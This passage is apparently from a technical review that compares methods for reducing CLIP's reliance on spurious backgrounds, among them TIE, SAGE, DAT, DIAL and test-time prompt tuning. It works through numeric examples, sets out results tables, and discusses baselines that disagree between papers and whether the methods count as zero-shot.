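Lu and colleagues argue that projection removes too much. Their method, TIE, instead moves the image embedding by a fixed amount. In a made-up example, each embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 for a water background and −1 for land, and the second is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, so a landbird on water is at $(1,-1)$. Let the difference between the two class text embeddings be $d=(1,0.5)$, so that CLIP answers "waterbird" when $d\cdot z$ is positive for an image embedding $z$. The landbird on water scores $1-0.5=0.5$, so CLIP wrongly answers "waterbird".

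If the text "a photo with a water background" pointed exactly along the first axis, projection would set the first number to zero, and CLIP would label all four groups correctly. But captions that mention water often come with pictures of waterbirds, so the text direction probably leans towards waterbirds as well. Take $v=(0.8,0.6)$. The landbird's component along $v$ is $0.8-0.6=0.2$, and projection moves it to

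$$(1,-1)-0.2\,(0.8,0.6)=(0.84,-1.12),$$

which scores 0.28 and is still wrong.

Translation subtracts the average component of all pictures with the same background. A waterbird on water has a component of 1.4 and a landbird on water 0.2, so the average is 0.8 if the two are equally common. Translation moves the landbird to

$$(1,-1)-0.8\,(0.8,0.6)=(0.36,-1.48),$$

which scores −0.38 and gets the right label. With the opposite direction for land, the scores of all four groups are:

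| Picture | Original | Projection | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1.50 | −0.04 | 0.62 |
| Landbird on water | 0.50 | 0.28 | −0.38 |
| Waterbird on land | −0.50 | −0.28 | 0.38 |
| Landbird on land | −1.50 | 0.04 | −0.62 |

The original scores are wrong for the two unusual groups, projection is wrong for all four, and translation is right for all four. The numbers here are unkind to projection on purpose. In general, if $v$ points along $(1,\alpha)$ and $d=(1,\beta)$, a picture with background $a$ and class $y$ scores

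$$\frac{(\beta-\alpha)(y-\alpha a)}{1+\alpha^2}\ \text{after projection and}\quad \beta y+\frac{\alpha(\alpha-\beta)}{1+\alpha^2}\,a\ \text{after translation.}$$

For $\alpha$ below 1, projection classifies every group correctly if $\alpha<\beta$ and incorrectly if $\alpha>\beta$. Translation keeps the whole object term $\beta y$ and is much less sensitive to errors in $v$. Lu and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a model with random noise, where RoboShot's projection outperforms translation only when the text direction is almost exactly right.

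### TIE

TIE (text prompt based image embedding translation) encodes a description of each background, such as "a photo with a water background", and scales it to length 1 to get $v_a$. It then computes the average component $\lambda_a$ along $v_a$ over pictures with background $a$, and replaces the embedding $z$ of each such picture with

$$z-\lambda_a v_a.$$

The new score for a class text $t_k$ is

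$$(z-\lambda_a v_a)\cdot t_k=z\cdot t_k-\lambda_a\,(v_a\cdot t_k).$$

The last term is the same for all images with the same background. Panda subtracts a similar term, but it uses one correction for the whole batch, while TIE uses a separate one for each background.

With two classes, this amounts to moving the cut-off between "waterbird" and "landbird" separately for water and land backgrounds, so pictures with the same background keep their order. If TIE does well in every group, CLIP's original scores must already have ranked most waterbirds above most landbirds within each background. This supports Ma and colleagues' premise more directly than masking does, because the correction adds no information about the individual bird.

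TIE needs to know the true background of every test picture. A second version, TIE*, lets CLIP infer it by comparing the picture with the background descriptions. The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in per cent:

| Test set | Encoder | Zero-shot | TIE* | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/32 | 41.37 / 68.48 | 61.24 / 76.91 | 71.35 / 79.82 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 31.93 / 83.72 | 61.60 / 78.98 | 78.82 / 84.12 |
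| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 35.36 / 80.64 | 34.11 / 81.19 | 52.96 / 83.62 |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 73.35 / 81.20 | 81.98 / 84.27 | 84.60 / 86.17 |
| ISIC | BiomedCLIP | 42.21 / 70.21 | 61.11 / 71.68 | 65.87 / 69.90 |
| COVID-19 | BiomedCLIP | 44.83 / 61.81 | 50.22 / 61.08 | 52.17 / 62.50 |
| FMoW | ViT-L/14 | 18.06 / 26.02 | 19.84 / 26.65 | 20.19 / 26.62 |

ISIC has photographs of skin lesions, and coloured patches often appear next to the benign lesions. The COVID-19 set has chest X-rays, and its spurious feature is the patient's sex. FMoW has satellite images from five parts of the world. BiomedCLIP is a CLIP-style model for biomedical images.

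With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, using the true backgrounds instead of the ones TIE* infers raises worst-group accuracy by 17 points. The example above shows why mistakes about the background reduce accuracy. If TIE* mistakes the background of the landbird on water for land, it moves the embedding the wrong way, to $(1.64,-0.52)$, and the score for "waterbird" rises from 0.50 to 1.38.

A modest number of background labels closes most of this gap. Lu and colleagues trained a small ResNet-18 network to recognise the background from between 100 and 1,000 labelled Waterbirds pictures, and used its predictions in place of CLIP's. With 1,000 labels, ViT-B/32 performed nearly as well as it does with the true backgrounds. Since these labels contain no information about the birds, much of the benefit of labels on this test comes from identifying which correction to apply, and CLIP already had the bird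 information.

The direction computed from text can also be a poor match for the spurious direction in the image embeddings. Lu and colleagues suspect that the match is worse for ResNet-50, where TIE* did slightly worse than no correction. Even TIE, which was given the true backgrounds, did worse on that model than orthogonal projection, which reached 64.80%. Averaging five descriptions of each background, with words such as "forest" and "lake", raised the worst-group accuracy of TIE* by 4.5 points for ResNet-50 and 3.7 for ViT-B/32, but made no difference for ViT-L/14.

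### SAGE

SAGE (spuriousness-aware guided exploration) needs no description of the spurious feature. It uses 80 general templates, such as "a bright photo of a" and "a sketch of a". For each test picture, it computes a separation score for every template, which is the highest similarity with any class minus the lowest. It then classifies the picture using the template with the largest score.

SAGE's rationale is that a spurious association pulls the wrong class's score up towards the right class's, so a template with a wide gap between the two is probably less affected. But the gap can also be wide when the wrong class scores higher. Suppose a spider on a beach scores 0.28 for "spider" and 0.29 for "crab" with one template, and 0.25 and 0.29 with another. SAGE picks the second template, which favours the wrong class by more. With two classes, the template with the widest gap also has the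 lowest entropy, so SAGE selects confident templates much as TPT selects confident views. SAGE's theorem doesn't rule out selecting a confidently wrong template, since its conclusion is that a biased model scores the wrong class higher, possibly by a wide margin.

In practice, the choice helped more often than not. These are the results on Waterbirds, again with worst-group accuracy first:

| Model | Zero-shot | Random template | All 80 averaged | SAGE |
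|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 41.0 / 88.7 | 45.8 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 92.7 | 41.3 / 91.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.5 / 80.4 | 34.2 / 91.4 | 23.5 / 92.7 | 46.0 / 92.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.6 / 88.6 | 39.6 / 92.1 | 33.3 / 93.2 | 47.8 / 90.2 |
| ALIGN | 50.0 / 72.3 | 46.6 / 80.0 | 46.1 / 81.7 | 47.0 / 81.6 |
| AltCLIP | 37.2 / 90.3 | 34.1 / 88.0 | 29.6 / 88.3 | 42.6 / 89.1 |
| Mean | 36.7 / 84.1 | 40.1 / 87.8 | 36.2 / 89.7 | 44.9 / 88.9 |

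SAGE raised worst-group accuracy by 8.2 points on average. A template picked at random raised it by 3.4, so about two fifths of the improvement comes from dropping the baseline prompt, "an image of landbird". The separation score accounts for the remaining 4.8 points. This split is rough because the random-template figures are averages of only three runs. On CelebA, all of the gain came from selecting templates by score. The mean over the same five models rose from 75.3% to 80.6% with SAGE, while random templates gave 74.9%.

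SAGE may not need to choose a template separately for each image. On each dataset, it chose one template far more often than any other, such as "a bright photo of a" for Waterbirds with ViT-B/32. If using that template for every image gave the same accuracy, SAGE would be a way of finding one good prompt for a dataset, and its success would not be evidence that using a different prompt for each image helps.

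### DAT

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' method, density-aware translation (DAT), compares each test picture with reference pictures from every group. On Waterbirds, it uses 56 reference pictures per group from the training set, or 224 in all. That set has only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, so DAT uses all of them.

For a test picture with embedding $z$, DAT finds the $k$ nearest reference pictures in a group, with $k=10$ on Waterbirds, and computes

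$$D=\frac1k\sum_{o}\frac{\text{dist}_k(z)}{\text{dist}_k(o)},$$

where $o$ runs over those neighbours and $\text{dist}_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest reference picture. $D$ is close to 1 if the test picture lies among the group's examples, and larger if it lies further out than they do. DAT then divides the picture's similarity $s$ with the group's text by a power of this number:

$$\tilde s=\frac{s}{D^{\lambda}}.$$

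The final label is the class with the highest corrected score, either for one of its groups or for the average over its groups and the plain class text.

Suppose a landbird on water scores 0.25 for "a photo of a landbird in water" and 0.26 for "a photo of a waterbird in water", and that $D$ is 1.00 for the first group and 1.02 for the second. DAT uses $\lambda=10$ on Waterbirds, so the second score becomes $0.26/1.02^{10}\approx0.213$. The first stays at 0.25, so DAT picks "landbird", because the 2% difference in $D$ outweighs the 4% difference in similarity once $D$ is raised to the tenth power.

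DAT has the best results of the methods here on Waterbirds. Its zero-shot baselines are the same as those of Lu and colleagues. DAT* infers the backgrounds of the reference pictures from text, as TIE* does for test pictures:

| Encoder | Zero-shot | DAT* | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 41.37 / 68.48 | 64.02 / 82.33 | 75.08 / 80.36 |
| ViT-L/14 | 31.93 / 83.72 | 79.75 / 87.87 | 83.33 / 89.57 |
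| ResNet-50 | 35.36 / 80.64 | 63.71 / 82.65 | 75.08 / 83.83 |

On CelebA, DAT raised worst-group accuracy from 73.35% to 84.94% with ViT-L/14 but barely changed it with ViT-B/32 (78.89% before, 78.53% after). DAT doesn't depend much on clean labels. When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues assigned 15% of the Waterbirds references to the wrong group, worst-group accuracy with ViT-L/14 stayed at about 83.7%. The choice of words matters more, at least for DAT*, whose worst-group accuracy fell from 79.75% to 67.44% when they called the backgrounds "fluid" and "ground" instead of "water" and "land".

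With $\lambda$ at 10, the text may contribute little, and DAT could be working mainly as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture by the labelled examples it most resembles. Running such a classifier on the same 224 pictures without text would settle this, but Hasanebrahimi and colleagues don't report that test. Their results are good evidence that the image embeddings separate the birds on both backgrounds, but weaker evidence about what changing the text can do.

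One of their simpler comparisons is relevant to the suspicion that SEraser partly corrects a general preference for one class name. They subtracted the mean image embedding from every image embedding, and did the same for the texts. Like Panda's correction, this shifts a class's score equally for every image, so it can correct a fixed preference but not a background shortcut. Worst-group accuracy with ViT-L/14 rose from 31.93% to 53.66%, although average accuracy fell from 83.72% to 75.89%. With ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy rose only from 41.37% to 47.19%. A fixed preference seems to explain a large part of the larger model's poor worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and less of the smaller model's.

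### Finding the spurious direction without a description

Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, try to remove the spurious feature with less outside help. Their method, DIAL, uses a sparse autoencoder to split image embeddings into components. It looks for components that match a text such as "a photo of a male" and are more active in images that CLIP itself classifies as having that attribute. It then projects those components out, but only for images that look misclassified because they lie far from the average of their predicted class or are classified differently from their neighbours.

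A second version, DIAL+, needs no description of the attribute. For each suspicious picture, it switches off one component at a time and records which ones change CLIP's answer. It classifies components as spurious if they change the answer most often.

The results on Waterbirds depend heavily on the model. With ViT-L/14, DIAL+ raised worst-group accuracy from 31.93% to 69.18% and lowered average accuracy from 83.72% to 82.25%. With ViT-B/32, it raised worst-group accuracy only from 41.37% to 42.26%, while DIAL, which had the descriptions, reached 52.82%. Yalavarthi and colleagues suggest that "land background" and "water background" cover too many kinds of scene for a short description to capture. That may explain DIAL's difficulties but not those of DIAL+, which doesn't use a description. Another possibility is that the components that most often change an answer sometimes describe the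 bird.

The larger model's result is still notable because nobody named the background. On CelebA, DIAL+ was also within 0.1 points of DIAL for both models.

### Whether these methods are zero-shot

All of these methods leave CLIP's weights alone, and most of their papers call them zero-shot. They use quite different amounts of information beyond the class names:

| Method | What it changes | What it needs |
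|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection, ideal words | Text embeddings | Descriptions of the backgrounds |
| PerceptionCLIP | Choice of text | Descriptions of the possible backgrounds |
| RoboShot | Image embeddings | A language model's list of harmful and helpful features |
| TIE* | Image embeddings | Descriptions of the backgrounds, and a set of pictures for the averages |
| TIE | Image embeddings | The same, and the true background of each test picture |
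| SAGE | Choice of template | 80 general templates |
| DAT | Scores | Descriptions of the groups, and reference pictures with known class and background |
| DIAL | Image embeddings | A trained sparse autoencoder, many test pictures at once, and descriptions of the attributes |
| DIAL+ | Image embeddings | The same as DIAL, without the descriptions |

The formula for TIE averages over images, and according to Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, the published code takes those images from the task's training set. Yalavarthi and colleagues make the same objection to both versions of TIE and describe their own method as free of additional data. But their autoencoder was trained on a large collection of images, and for the medical tests they trained one on biomedical images. DAT* infers the backgrounds of its reference images but not their classes, so it appears to need class labels too.

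Lu and colleagues defend the term on the grounds that TIE involves no training, no class labels and no language model. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue that DAT never updates the model and uses the reference pictures only to measure the shape of each group in the embedding space. They add that rival methods also use outside material. For example, PerceptionCLIP can use image retrieval and a language model to build its list of contexts, and one variant of RoboShot learns from unlabelled training pictures and a small labelled validation set.

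This is a reasonable defence of the comparison with TIE, which also uses the training set, but it does little to justify calling DAT zero-shot. People usually call a classifier zero-shot if it has seen no labelled examples of the task, and DAT uses 224 of them for every Waterbirds prediction. It is better described as a few-shot method with frozen encoders. The distinction matters for test-time tuning, where a method may have only one image and a list of class names. Of the methods in the table, only SAGE works under those conditions. RoboShot needs only a language model in addition, and the purely text-based methods need only a user who can guess which backgrounds will cause problems.

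### Different baselines for the same model

It would be natural to rank the methods by worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but the papers don't agree even on how well CLIP does before any correction. These are zero-shot results in per cent:

| Encoder | Source | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | *SAGE* | 27.6 | 88.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | Lu and colleagues | 31.93 | 83.72 |
| ViT-L/14 | Ma and colleagues | 32.87 | 83.71 |
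| ViT-L/14 | Zawish and Davy | 50.8 | |
| ViT-L/14 | Rubinstein and colleagues | 83.6 | |
| ViT-B/32 | *SAGE* | 27.5 | 80.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | Ma and colleagues | 40.04 | 67.67 |
| ViT-B/32 | Lu and colleagues | 41.37 | 68.48 |

An encoder's name doesn't specify its weights. Rubinstein and colleagues used OpenAI's weights, and Zawish and Davy used a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B. Yalavarthi and colleagues also name LAION-2B for their ViT-L/14, and their baseline equals that of Lu and colleagues to two decimals, so both baselines probably come from the same weights. Yet that baseline is almost 19 points below Zawish and Davy's, so differences in weights don't fully explain why the baselines differ.

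The class texts also differ. Lu and colleagues wrote "a photo of a landbird", *SAGE* used "an image of landbird", and Rubinstein and colleagues used species names. In *SAGE*'s tests, replacing the baseline prompt with a random template changed ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy by 12 points, which is as large as many of the gains these papers report for their methods.

Rerunning a rival method doesn't solve the problem, because the rerun can give a very different score. Lu and colleagues report 61.60% for TIE* with ViT-L/14, while *SAGE* reports 39.1%. SAGE scores almost 9 points above the lower figure but 14 below the higher one. With ViT-B/32, TIE* outperforms SAGE even in *SAGE*'s own runs, by 55.8% to 46.0%.

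Results can also be miscopied from one paper to another. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues list RoboShot with ResNet-50 at 69.60% worst-group accuracy and 96.05% average accuracy, but Lu and colleagues, who ran it, reported 26.61% and 69.06%. Both papers give the gap between the two accuracies as 42.45 points, which matches only Lu and colleagues' figures.

Comparing gains over each paper's own baseline is somewhat better, but a low baseline leaves more room to improve. With ViT-B/32, SAGE and TIE* had similar gains in their respective papers (18.5 and 19.9 points), but SAGE's baseline was almost 14 points lower.

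The comparison between TIE* and SEraser is more reliable, because their baselines differ by little more than a percentage point. With ViT-B/32, SEraser reached 65.25% in the worst group and TIE* reached 61.24%. With ViT-L/14, SEraser reached 58.88% and TIE* 61.60%, while ideal words did better than both at 64.17%. On Waterbirds, optimising the prompt for each picture therefore shows no clear advantage over a fixed calculation. SEraser requires the bird's location in each picture, whereas the other two methods require knowledge of what kinds of background to expect.

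## Broad comparisons of test-time methods

Papers that introduce a method usually run their own comparisons with rival methods, and the differing Waterbirds baselines show how much the weights and class texts can change the result. Two recent studies instead run many test-time methods on the same models and datasets in a shared code base. They help to judge the general benefits and drawbacks of prompt tuning, but not whether it suppresses shortcuts, because neither includes SEraser or any groups defined by a spurious feature. A third study includes such groups but covers ordinary classifiers instead of CLIP.

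### Gains since TPT

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, ran 15 methods on 15 datasets. Eight of the methods adapt to each test image separately, as TPT does. The other seven treat the test images as a stream and reuse information from earlier ones. All methods started from the same weights and the prompt "a photo of a". Ten of the datasets count as fine-grained in this literature, and the other five are ImageNet and the four variants on which Shu and colleagues tested TPT. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, leaving out ImageNet itself:

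| Encoder | Datasets | CLIP | TPT | Best later single-image method | Best streaming method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Fine-grained | 55.84 | 57.80 | 57.37 (C-TPT) | 59.38 (ECALP) |
| ViT-B/16 | Fine-grained | 63.71 | 64.85 | 64.86 (MTA) | 67.95 (ECALP) |
| ViT-B/32 | Fine-grained | 59.85 | 60.44 | 61.13 (MTA) | 63.51 (ECALP) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet variants | 40.70 | 43.83 | 44.24 (ZERO) | 44.86 (BoostAdapter) |
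| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet variants | 57.20 | 60.80 | 62.48 (ZERO) | 62.52 (DMN) |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet variants | 47.84 | 50.55 | 53.45 (ZERO) | 53.93 (DMN) |

Sheng and colleagues conclude that later methods bring only limited gains over TPT. This holds for single-image methods on fine-grained datasets, where the largest gain is 0.7 points, but less well for the ImageNet variants, where ZERO improves on CLIP ViT-B/32 by 5.6 points, compared with 2.7 for TPT. ZERO and MTA don't tune a prompt. ZERO picks the label by a vote among the most confident views, and MTA computes a robust average of the views' embeddings. In five of the six rows, the best later single-image method does no prompt tuning.

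The streaming methods do better on fine-grained datasets, but much of their lead can come from a single dataset. TDA, which stores confident examples of each class as it goes, beats TPT by an average of 1.4 points with ViT-B/16. About 70% of that lead comes from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images showing ten kinds of land use, where TDA is 10.2 points ahead.

TPT's gains also shrink or disappear on other models. On SigLIP, a CLIP-style model with a different training loss, TPT raised fine-grained accuracy from 73.89% to 74.12%, while every other single-image method lowered it. On a version of CLIP fine-tuned to resist adversarial attacks, TPT lowered fine-grained accuracy from 36.23% to 35.96%.

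Several of these researchers also developed R-TPT, one of the methods they compared. It scored below TPT on the fine-grained datasets with all three CLIP encoders, so there is little sign that they favoured it.

### Calibration and adversarial robustness

Sheng and colleagues also measured calibration, or how closely confidence matches accuracy. They sorted the predictions into 20 intervals of confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

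$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{20}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\big|,$$

where $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions fall in interval $m$, with accuracy $\text{acc}_m$ and average confidence $\text{conf}_m$. If the model is 90% confident on 100 images and gets 70 of them right, the gap for that interval is 20 points. These are the results on the fine-grained datasets with ResNet-50, in per cent:

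| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.84 | 5.70 |
| C-TPT | 57.37 | 6.61 |
| TDA | 58.10 | 9.21 |
| TPT | 57.80 | 11.30 |
| TPS | 56.86 | 21.16 |
| ECALP | 59.38 | 32.21 |

TPT doubled the calibration error, as might be expected, since it lowers entropy whether or not the answer is right. C-TPT, which adds a calibration term to TPT, avoided most of that increase and kept most of the gain in accuracy. ECALP was the most accurate and the worst calibrated.

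Poor calibration doesn't imply less accurate labels, but it matters when uncertain images are passed to a person for checking. If CLIP confidently labels a spider a crab, that image won't be checked. SEraser may have the same problem because its full objective also lowers entropy on the object, but the accuracies Ma and colleagues report don't measure calibration.

To test adversarial robustness, Sheng and colleagues changed each pixel by a tiny amount chosen to make unadapted CLIP fail. On nine of the fine-grained datasets, the accuracy of both CLIP and TPT with ViT-B/16 fell to almost zero, while ZERO and R-TPT, which both combine predictions from several views, kept about 40%. (The published averages for CLIP and TPT are 1.82% and 1.92%, but nearly all of that comes from the tenth dataset, FGVCAircraft. CLIP's 18.06% there is identical to its accuracy on the unaltered pictures with ViT-B/32,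 and the same holds for most of the other methods, so this column is probably a copying error.)

The attack uses noise that people can barely see, so resistance to it doesn't show that a method can resist misleading backgrounds. A related test of the streaming methods is more relevant. When Sheng and colleagues mixed adversarial images into the stream, TDA's accuracy on the unaltered images fell from 58.05% to 56.45%, and four other streaming methods also lost more than one percentage point. They suspect that the methods had stored wrongly labelled images in memory. Similarly, if a method stored an image of a spider on a beach as a crab, its accuracy on later images of spiders could fall.

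### How much the update contributes

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen et al., 2026) sorts more than 20 methods by what they update at test time. Some update parameters, such as the prompt or the normalisation layers. Others keep the parameters fixed and update a memory of earlier test images. The rest update nothing and only change how they combine the evidence in the current image.

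To separate the update from the other ingredients, they varied one ingredient at a time in TPT and TPS. TPS has the same objective as TPT but shifts the text embedding of each class directly. It therefore escapes the restriction that the same few context vectors must serve every class. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-A with ViT-B/16, where unadapted CLIP gets 47.87%:

| Setting | TPT | TPS |
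|---|---|---|
| One step, most confident 10% of 64 views | 52.03 | 58.47 |
| Twenty steps | 56.11 | 59.21 |
| One step, all 64 views | 49.07 | 50.75 |

Using more views with a single optimisation step added 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS. Huang and colleagues conclude that the quantity and quality of the views matter more than the optimisation. This is clearly true for TPS, which gained 7.7 points from filtering the views and 0.7 from nineteen extra steps. But for TPT, the extra steps added 4.1 points, more than either filtering or adding views.

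However, the apparent benefit of those extra steps may be misleading. Huang and colleagues list plain gradient descent as their default optimiser, whereas Shu and colleagues used AdamW, which makes the first step large enough to matter. Shu and colleagues reached 54.77% with one step, about the same as Huang and colleagues reached with four (54.79%). The later steps therefore probably compensate in part for a small first one. Raising the learning rate is not a simple fix, since a tenfold increase from the default lowered TPT's result to 47.44%, slightly below unadapted CLIP.

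Another experiment tested how the quality of the views affects tuning. Without a reset after each image, TPT's accuracy fell from 50.6% on the first 500 images to 3.3% on the last. Huang and colleagues then used the true labels to keep only views that CLIP classified correctly, and tuned with the same entropy objective. Accuracy stayed between 58.8% and 66.7%. It dropped only slightly when they replaced a fifth of the correct views with incorrect ones, but collapsed when they replaced half. No real method could match these scores, because true labels aren't available at test time. But the results show that the same objective can help or do great damage, depending on how many of the views CLIP classifies correctly.

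### Prompts, memories and normalisation layers

No kind of update did best everywhere. These are average accuracies in per cent with ViT-B/16:

| Method | What it updates | ImageNet variants | Fine-grained | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Nothing | 57.20 | 63.76 | 25.51 |
| TPT | Prompt | 59.91 | 64.99 | 25.55 |
| TPS | Class text embeddings | 63.01 | 65.17 | 27.43 |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers | 57.86 | 64.33 | 34.98 |
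| TDA | Memory of examples | 58.50 | 66.49 | 27.86 |
| OnZeta | Memory of class statistics | 59.86 | 69.39 | 29.38 |
| ZERO | Nothing, views vote | 60.93 | 64.11 | 22.95 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of change in the images. Noise and blur alter the low-level signals that normalisation layers rescale, so updating those layers helps. Unfamiliar fine-grained classes require information about the whole dataset, which a memory can provide but a single image can't. The effect also depends on the encoder. BATCLIP, which also updates normalisation layers, raised accuracy on corrupted images to 30.91% with ViT-B/16 but lowered fine-grained accuracy from 55.94% to 23.85% with ResNet-50.

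Much of TPS's apparent lead over TPT on the ImageNet variants seems to come from better starting text. Huang and colleagues gave TPS class descriptions written by GPT-4, but gave TPT only "a photo of a". When Sheng and colleagues gave both methods the same short prompt, TPS's lead fell from 3.1 points to 1.0, and TPT was slightly ahead on the fine-grained datasets. Freeing each class from the shared context vectors therefore helped little, at least with an objective that rewards confidence.

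OnZeta's ranking also varies between studies. It has the highest fine-grained average in Huang and colleagues' results, where it uses seven templates, but ranks sixth of the seven streaming methods in Sheng and colleagues' results, where it uses one. Comparisons between methods can be unfair even with a shared code base if the prompt wording differs.

### Computing cost

Sheng and colleagues measured time and memory on 1,000 ImageNet images with ViT-B/16 and an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card:

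| Method | What it updates | Seconds per image | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Nothing | 0.07 | 1.4 |
| TDA | Memory of examples | 0.07 | 1.4 |
| MTA | Nothing | 0.12 | 1.5 |
| ZERO | Nothing | 0.38 | 1.6 |
| TPS | Class text embeddings | 0.06 | 1.5 |
| TPT | Prompt | 0.44 | 14.7 |
| DynaPrompt | Several prompts | 1.16 | 43.0 |

TPT takes about six times as long as CLIP and uses about ten times as much memory. The smaller differences in time are unreliable. TPS appears faster than plain CLIP, which is unlikely because it processes 64 views, and ZERO takes three times as long as MTA although neither tunes anything. The timings therefore partly reflect how efficiently each method was implemented.

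Huang and colleagues timed test-time methods on ImageNet-A using an older GPU. Most methods without tuning took 0.10 to 0.15 seconds per image. They report 0.35 seconds for TPT, although their total of 1,546 seconds for 7,500 images works out to 0.21. With 20 steps, TPT took 3.2 seconds per image. DiffTPT, which generates extra views with a diffusion model, took 21 seconds per image, or almost 44 hours for the whole dataset.

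They also report much less memory for TPT, 3.8 GiB. The number of classes probably explains most of the difference, since ImageNet has 1,000 and ImageNet-A only 200. To tune the prompt, TPT has to run every class name through the text encoder and compute gradients through it, while TPS does neither. SEraser tunes the same context vectors as TPT, so its memory use should also grow with the number of classes. This would hardly matter for two class names like "spider" and "crab", but it would for CounterAnimal's 1,000.

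### Why average accuracy can't reveal a suppressed shortcut

Suppose 5% of the images in a test set have a misleading background. If a method changes accuracy by $\Delta_m$ on these images and by $\Delta_u$ on the rest, the average changes by

$$0.95\,\Delta_u+0.05\,\Delta_m.$$

If 5% of the test images have misleading backgrounds, a method that gains 2 points on the other images and loses 20 on the misleading ones raises average accuracy by 0.9 points. A method with the opposite effects lowers it by 0.9 points, even though it makes the shortcut much weaker. TPT's average gain of 1.1 points on the fine-grained datasets with ViT-B/16 could therefore accompany either more or less reliance on the background.

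For some of these datasets, it isn't clear what ignoring the background would mean. SUN397's labels are types of scene, EuroSAT's are land uses, and DTD's are textures.

Corrupted images are no better as a test, because the noise and blur in ImageNet-C leave objects in their usual settings. A blurred cow is still on grass, and the grass may become a more useful clue when the cow is hard to see. DeYO's lead on ImageNet-C is therefore not evidence that it suppresses shortcuts, though its Waterbirds result is. ImageNet-A is the closest to a suitable test because some of its photographs have unusual backgrounds, but it doesn't label which ones.

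Averages can also make confidence seem more reliable than it is. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.93 between the entropy of CLIP's predictions and its accuracy across batches of images, and they treat low entropy as a good sign that a prediction is right. But in the worst group of Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 was least accurate where its entropy was lowest. Both findings can hold for one model because a small group has little effect on a batch's accuracy. Both code bases are public, so someone could run the same methods on Waterbirds with fixed class texts and report results for all four groups.

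### Rankings when the groups are known

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, did report accuracy by group. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers from scratch, let them learn a shortcut, and then tried to correct them with five methods. Unlike test-time tuning, most of these methods retrain part or all of the network:

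- DFR refits the last layer on equally many images from each group.
- Group DRO gives more weight to groups with a high loss.
- P-ClArC projects the spurious direction out of the network's internal features.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network to be insensitive to that direction.
- CFKD edits images until the classifier changes its answer. If a teacher finds that the true class hasn't changed, the edited image joins the training set with its original label.

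Apart from one small medical dataset, the training sets had 800 images, with only eight in each rare group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for five of the nine tests:

| Task and spurious feature | Rare groups | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright squares, background brightness | 1 | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 63.0 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
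| Smiling, watermark | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | 14.3 | 65.4 | 84.4 |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital | 2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital | 1 | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| Growth of follicles, size | 2 | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Four of the five methods come first in at least one row. Even with the same task and hospitals, changing the mix of groups moved RR-ClArC from first to fourth and made CFKD worse than no correction. A ranking based on Waterbirds alone could be just as fragile, but these results come from small networks and don't show how much rankings vary for CLIP.

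Delzer and Bender consider CFKD the most consistently effective method because it had the best average over groups in six of the nine tests. Bender helped develop it. It was also the only method with a teacher, a model trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert, so it had information the others lacked.

The other four methods need group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to get them automatically with SpRAy, which sorts images by the similarity of their heat maps, but the labels were too poor to use in four of the nine tests. On the follicles, RR-ClArC raised the average over groups from 72.5% to 79.8% with true labels but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels.

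Choosing a method's settings also requires labels. In most of the tests, the validation set had two images from each rare group, so the measured accuracy there could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A setting that is right 50% of the time would then score higher than one that is right 70% of the time in about 17% of cases, and tie with it in another 36%. Test-time methods have this problem too. SEraser needs no group labels to tune a prompt, but choosing its learning rate for the worst group requires enough labelled images from that group to measure the difference.
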